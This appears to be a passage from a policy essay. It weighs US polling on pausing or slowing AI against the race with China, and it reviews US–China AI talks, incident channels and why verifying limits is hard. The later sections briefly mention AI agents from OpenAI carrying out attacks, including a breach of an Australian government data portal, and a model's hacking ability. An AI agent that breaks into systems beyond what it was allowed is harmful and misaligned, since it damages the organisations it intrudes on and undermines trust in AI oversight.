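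The wording probably explains more, because it is easier to agree to a halt that ends with a safety test than to one with no stated end. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults what American AI companies should do about the speed of research and development. Twelve percent said stop, 43 percent said slow down and 37 percent said keep the current pace. Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults whether companies should stop or slow down until the safety of powerful AI systems "can be evaluated". Thirty percent said stop, 47 percent said slow down and 14 percent said keep the current pace.

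The best-known figure on superintelligence comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, conducted in the autumn of 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Roussel and colleagues report that 64 percent believed superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. According to the institute's analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such policies, but Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work there, also cite a supporting Reuters/Ipsos poll. The 64 percent figure is good evidence that Americans want proof of safety first, but it doesn't show how long they would wait for it, or whether they would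 wait if China did not.

Support was lower in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken just after Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted development to continue. People who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were almost evenly split, 44 to 40 percent.

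Republicans are also more likely to say AI is advancing too fast than to want companies to slow down. In the three polls that asked about AI's pace and reported results by party, 54 to 59 percent of Republicans said it was too fast. In the CBS News poll, which asked what companies should do, 41 percent of Republicans wanted them to slow down or stop.

### What changes when the question mentions China

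America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people the same question about AI development before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits.

The 14-point rise is large but may exaggerate the lasting effect of mentioning China. Respondents had just been told to think about one side's best argument, and some may have guessed what the pollster wanted to hear when asked the question again. In a real debate, they would also hear from people who think the race itself is dangerous.

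Other pollsters asked only once and gave a reason or a drawback with each option. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, worked with Gallup on one such survey in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep its safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and a June 2026 poll by Narrative Strategies also found majorities in favor of caution, using questions that did not name a rival.

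Two polls did name China. Fox News reported one in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The other, which TIME reported in June 2024, came from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules.

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
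| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at more risk | 62% to 20% |
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | Move carefully, to understand and manage the risks | Move quickly, to lead the world and secure the benefits | 68% to 25% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage the risks | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
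| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible, to outpace China | 50% to 23% |

The fast option did no better in the Fox News poll, which named China, than in the Narrative Strategies poll, which did not. But the polls also differed in their dates, samples and other wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of naming China. The fast option did worst in the Gallup survey, where choosing it meant giving up safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's cautious option had the added appeal of promising to hold China back too, so people who chose it were not necessarily willing for the United States to slow down alone.

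*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports a more direct test. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between looser rules for AI and stricter ones that might mean the United States losing its lead to China. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The question comes close to testing the fourth premise of the overtaking argument because it includes a possible downside of caution. However, it presented the loss of the lead only as a possibility, so voters could choose stricter rules and still hope that China would not catch up.

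The result fits earlier polling. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute and YouGov gave 1,118 Americans five versions of the argument that it is better for the United States to have advanced AI than for China to have it. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that a majority was unpersuaded by each version. In the same poll, 63 percent thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The institute's later polling suggests that most people would prefer something milder than a ban. When it asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, 66 percent chose mandatory safety standards and 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful systems, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

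### Wanting both safety and the lead

Americans who prefer caution still care about the AI race. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar result from a survey of 2,000 people that spring. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, although 55 percent in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

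These answers are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and still keep a lead, or if China slows down too. Otherwise people have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, and a poll that asks about each separately doesn't show which they would prefer. Politicians can therefore cite the same survey in support of opposite policies.

Americans seem to care more about AI safety than about competing with China. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Support for keeping AI under human control was similar in both parties, but the parties disagreed about competing with China (Labow, *Most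 adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the poll, objected to the reasoning "they’re doing it, so we have to do it".

Tests of AI models put the United States ahead of China on every broad measure of capability in June 2026, but many Americans did not think it was ahead. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults that month for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, only 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were level and 33 percent were unsure.

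This makes it harder to interpret support for caution "even if" America falls behind. Voters who think China is already ahead may see no lead to lose. If they knew America was ahead, they might value the lead more, or they might feel safer about slowing down. None of these polls tests whether people's answers change when they learn the estimated size of the American lead.

Pew also found that 26 percent of people under 30 thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over. Among Republicans, 54 percent held that view, as did 34 percent of Democrats.

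### Opinion in other countries, including China

Politico's September poll also covered five other Western countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. In several of the countries, a majority would accept falling behind others in AI for a safer approach. This is easier for them to accept than for Americans, since Germany and Britain are not ahead of China in AI.

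*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents chose between imaginary policies whose features varied at random. This design lets researchers separate the appeal of each feature from that of the others. On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, rules made by governments rather than private bodies, and international rules rather than national ones. Supporters of a shared slowdown can cite the last preference, but the experiment did not test what people would want if a rival refused to join.

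Good evidence about Chinese opinion is much scarcer. In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities, for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Asked to compare possible causes of human extinction, the students ranked AI lowest.

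Some of these students will work in Chinese laboratories and ministries, so their optimism matters. They aren't typical of the Chinese public, though, and people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The survey also took place more than two years before the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival. And a person can expect great benefits from AI but still prefer to reach them slowly rather than race the United States.

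### An experiment on messages about an arms race

Polls with different wording usually differ in other ways too. A survey experiment avoids this by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and then asking everyone the same questions. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) included one in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov carried out in June 2018.

All the respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others also read a short news article with one of three messages:

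- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity. The article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both.

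GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, reports that neither the call to stay ahead of China nor Hawking's appeal changed opinion much, but Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. Respondents answered on a scale of agreement, so this figure is not the share of people who changed their minds. Those who read the warning were also more likely to see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, might better explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

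The one effect might be due to chance, because three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, tests at the usual 5 percent level would still show at least one effect about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Hawking's message also warned of war but did not have the same result, which is another reason for caution, although its speaker and the rest of its text were different.

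The experiment also can't measure how much the idea of a race with China affects people, because even the group given no article had just read that a race was beginning. It tested the effect of further arguments, and the first message may have failed only because respondents already had China in mind. In 2018 the subject was weapons and surveillance, not whether to pause work on general-purpose models.

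### Role-playing the race

Players in a policy game, unlike poll respondents, have to deal with a rival's response to their choices. In 2018, researchers began developing Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams act for governments and technology companies as AI advances. It is meant to explore possible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years. A specialist in gathering expert judgements questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen. The facilitators reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but had trouble making them robust. Good cybersecurity was very important, an unexpected crisis could change the course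 of a game, and companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments.

The conflict between companies and governments is useful evidence because most formal models of the race leave it out. The difficulty of making agreements last also fits Gan's results for a shared pause. But the facilitators don't report how often agreements succeeded or how often players gave up safety for speed, and after running dozens of games, they may remember the dramatic ones best.

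The rules also influence what players learn, because the designer has to decide how dangerous advanced AI is and how much safety work helps. If the rules make a careless race likely to end in disaster, players who discover this have learned what the designer believes. How players negotiate is more informative because the rules determine less of it. Even so, players don't have to get a generous deal with China through Congress or live with the consequences of gambling on winning the race.

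## What the two governments have agreed on in talks since 2017

Since 2017 the American and Chinese governments have both accepted several international declarations on AI, supported each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and reached a few understandings between their presidents. None of these is legally binding, and none limits how fast either country may develop AI.

### Weapons without a human decision

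In November 2017, government experts met at the UN in Geneva for their first formal discussion of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

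In April 2018 China told the group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly, counting only those that were lethal, worked without human intervention from start to finish, could not be stopped once launched, killed indiscriminately and learned to do more than people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly have restricted the Chinese army. The American delegation thought it was too early for a new treaty and argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

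In 2019 both countries accepted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not require either country to stop building any weapons.

### Declarations and who signed them

Governments agreed on general principles for civilian AI more quickly. In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI, such as transparency, security and accountability. China is not an OECD member and did not take part, but a month later it joined the rest of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in accepting much the same principles. The table shows how the two governments responded to these two texts and nine later ones.

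| Date | Text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | OECD principles | Accepted | Not a member |
| June 2019 | G20 principles | Accepted | Accepted |
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Accepted | Accepted |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Accepted | Accepted |
| November 2023 | American declaration on military AI, final version | Wrote it | Did not join |
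| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Supported it |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping poorer countries build up AI | Supported it | Proposed it |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Accepted | Did not join |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Accepted |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Did not join | Did not join |
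| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration on the benefits of AI | Accepted | Accepted |

Both governments accepted six of the eleven, and could honour those six without changing much. The Bletchley Declaration is the most notable because of its subject. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China signed on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed that governments should help test new models before companies release them. The two UN resolutions passed without a vote, and both left out military AI.

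The texts on military AI attracted less support as they became more specific. They came from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began. About 60 countries, including China, joined a vague call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number joined a more concrete blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted a list of 20 principles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared binding themselves while their adversaries stayed free.

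China's refusal to endorse the Seoul blueprint is hard to explain by the text alone. The blueprint included a clause on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi accepted a similar point in a meeting with Joe Biden. He may have disliked that American allies led the Seoul process. But the Seoul clause also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, such as early warning, while Xi and Biden spoke only of the decision itself.

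Rivalry with China cannot explain every American refusal. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and Britain also declined to sign. The American administration changed more than China did between the summits in The Hague in 2023 and A Coruña in 2026.

### China's proposals and the UN panel

China has also put forward its own plans for governing AI. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in the city. The plan, which has the UN as its main forum, covers shared infrastructure, open-source technology, risk assessment and help for developing countries, but includes no call to slow AI development.

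These proposals suit China because American export controls deny it the best chips, and a norm of open access would make those controls harder to defend. The proposals also appeal to many poorer countries for reasons unrelated to China. In its AI plan, released the same month, the Trump administration promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue among governments. The resolution passed without a vote, but when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules, so China's support for the UN and American opposition to it don't show that China is more willing to accept limits.

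### The first direct talks

Fudan University traces official talks on AI between the two countries to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start them. Officials held one session, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format while Biden was president.

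In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes the understanding firmer than a remark by one side. However, they did not sign a text or establish a way to verify compliance.

### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent announced a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. A few days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue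 on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol.

Much of the impetus seems to have come from the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials at first suspected that the model's reputation was American hype, or a pretext for denying them access. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave its telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication, but she also expects it to keep pushing AI agents to leap ahead.

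Bessent gave a different reason for the American side, saying in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries could have these discussions because the United States was in the lead. That fits Anthropic's expectation that talks go best when the American lead is large. But a large lead doesn't necessarily make Washington willing to slow down, as Trump made clear in September.

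### Washington, September 2026

Four days before Xi's White House visit, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other.

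On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control AI". Two days later, at the White House, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump was rejecting an international authority over AI, which Xi did not propose at the White House. The two statements therefore do not directly conflict, although The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) points to an apparent difference between them. Xi's principle is also broad enough to cover almost any policy, including China's existing rules for chatbots.

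At the summit, the two countries set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents, according to the American version quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government described both results in nearly the same words. The White House also said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it respected the American wording.

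Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more, while most estimates put it at three to eight months. He also said that a leader doesn't "open it up", and that he wasn't looking to do so. Refusing to open up would also rule out any agreement that inspectors could enforce, since they would need some access.

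The two armed forces also made a little progress. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, officers and officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November. The history of the military hotline is a warning for the AI channel, because a hotline is least reliable in a political crisis, when the two countries would need it most. Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since.

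### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Testing before release is the closest the talks have come to addressing the development of frontier models, but he proposed only to compare methods, not to require tests or delay models that failed them.

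On 16 November Washington announced its new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Beijing's account of the meeting included a call to keep AI under human control and didn't mention the chip limits.

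AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on American television the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no autonomous AI in major military actions. On its face, this extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to war in general. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement is not in any written statement from the talks. Xi's published remark, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, is about AI in general and doesn't mention the military.

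The understanding is also too vague to guide an officer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, an army could use a swarm of drones that picks its own targets for hours. Confirming each strike would sacrifice much of the speed that makes such a swarm attractive. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies.

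Trump added that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump suggested that exports of advanced chips had let other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

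The promised November exchange apparently produced nothing more specific. Neither government seems to have published results from a separate session, and The Korea Times had taken "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself. The incident channel had made little progress either. The Straits Times reported in November that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation were still unclear. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

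### Rivalry, fear and better relations

The two governments have agreed on broad principles, help for poorer countries, human control of weapons and ways to warn each other. They have not agreed on chips, inspections or a limit on what either may build. The limits they have discussed apply only to use. China's 2018 position, the Lima understanding and Bessent's account of Shenzhen all leave each country free to develop whatever it likes. Neither country has committed to slowing down, so people who use the overtaking argument can correctly say that an American slowdown would have no Chinese commitment to match.

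One reading of this record is that competition keeps the two governments from agreeing on norms. Washington kept export controls out of the September talks, tightened them three days before Shenzhen and cited its lead as a reason not to slow AI development. China stayed out of the American declaration on military AI. Another reading is that fear of accidents makes rivals talk. The timing in 2026 offers some support for this, since the May talks followed Mythos and the incident channel followed the attacks by OpenAI's agents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

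The readings are compatible, because the two governments seem to have begun discussing AI out of fear, while competition has kept them from discussing subjects that would require them to give something up. But fear can also push a government to race. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous because people were using them in cyberattacks, and said the best defence for the United States was to keep its laboratories at the frontier.

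Both readings also leave out the state of relations between the two countries. Models became much more capable after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but officials did not hold a second one. Talks resumed in 2026 alongside a trade truce and a series of summits, when both presidents wanted results to announce. If better relations made the talks possible, a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end them regardless of what happens in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the discussions, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

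### Why verification is so hard to negotiate

The existing agreements were possible partly because they need little verification. Neither president wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep the Lima understanding even without the other's promise. But either country could gain a lead by secretly breaking a limit on the pace of AI development, so neither could rely on the other's promise to keep it.

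Human control of military AI is hard to verify because it leaves almost no physical trace. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors had left. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

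Limits on development would be somewhat easier to check, because satellites can find most of the large data centres that frontier training requires. Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the chips inside are doing. They would need a company's records of its training runs, monitoring software inside the data centre, or chips that record their own work. Each of these could also reveal how the company builds its models.

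Both governments have reasons to refuse that kind of access. The United States would risk showing a close rival the methods that keep America ahead, which is essentially Trump's objection to opening up. China suspects that monitoring devices would be used for spying or sabotage. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had such a backdoor. An honest count of China's chips would also show Washington how many had been smuggled in, and so where to tighten its controls.

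Chips are probably the easiest part of AI development to count, but Washington has refused to discuss them. A deal on compute would have to set how many chips China may have, which US export controls already try to do without China's consent. Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections that help enforce those controls. Even with perfect inspections, the two governments would not have agreed in September to limit the pace of AI development, because Trump had refused to slow down whatever China did.

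The dialogue could still lay some of the groundwork for an agreement to pause at a certain level of capability. Both countries would have to measure capability in the same way, so comparing test methods is a sensible place to start. The incident channel is easier to set up than inspections because each government decides for itself what to report, but this also makes it less useful. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the text would define an incident as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

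A government can't report an incident that it doesn't know about. One of the OpenAI breaches affected an Australian government data portal in June 2026, and Information Age reported that Australia, an American ally, learned of it only in September. To prevent retaliation, a warning to China would have to pass from the company to Washington and then to Beijing within hours. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Washington might therefore have to provide evidence such as the agent's logs, which would let Chinese officials see inside an American system.
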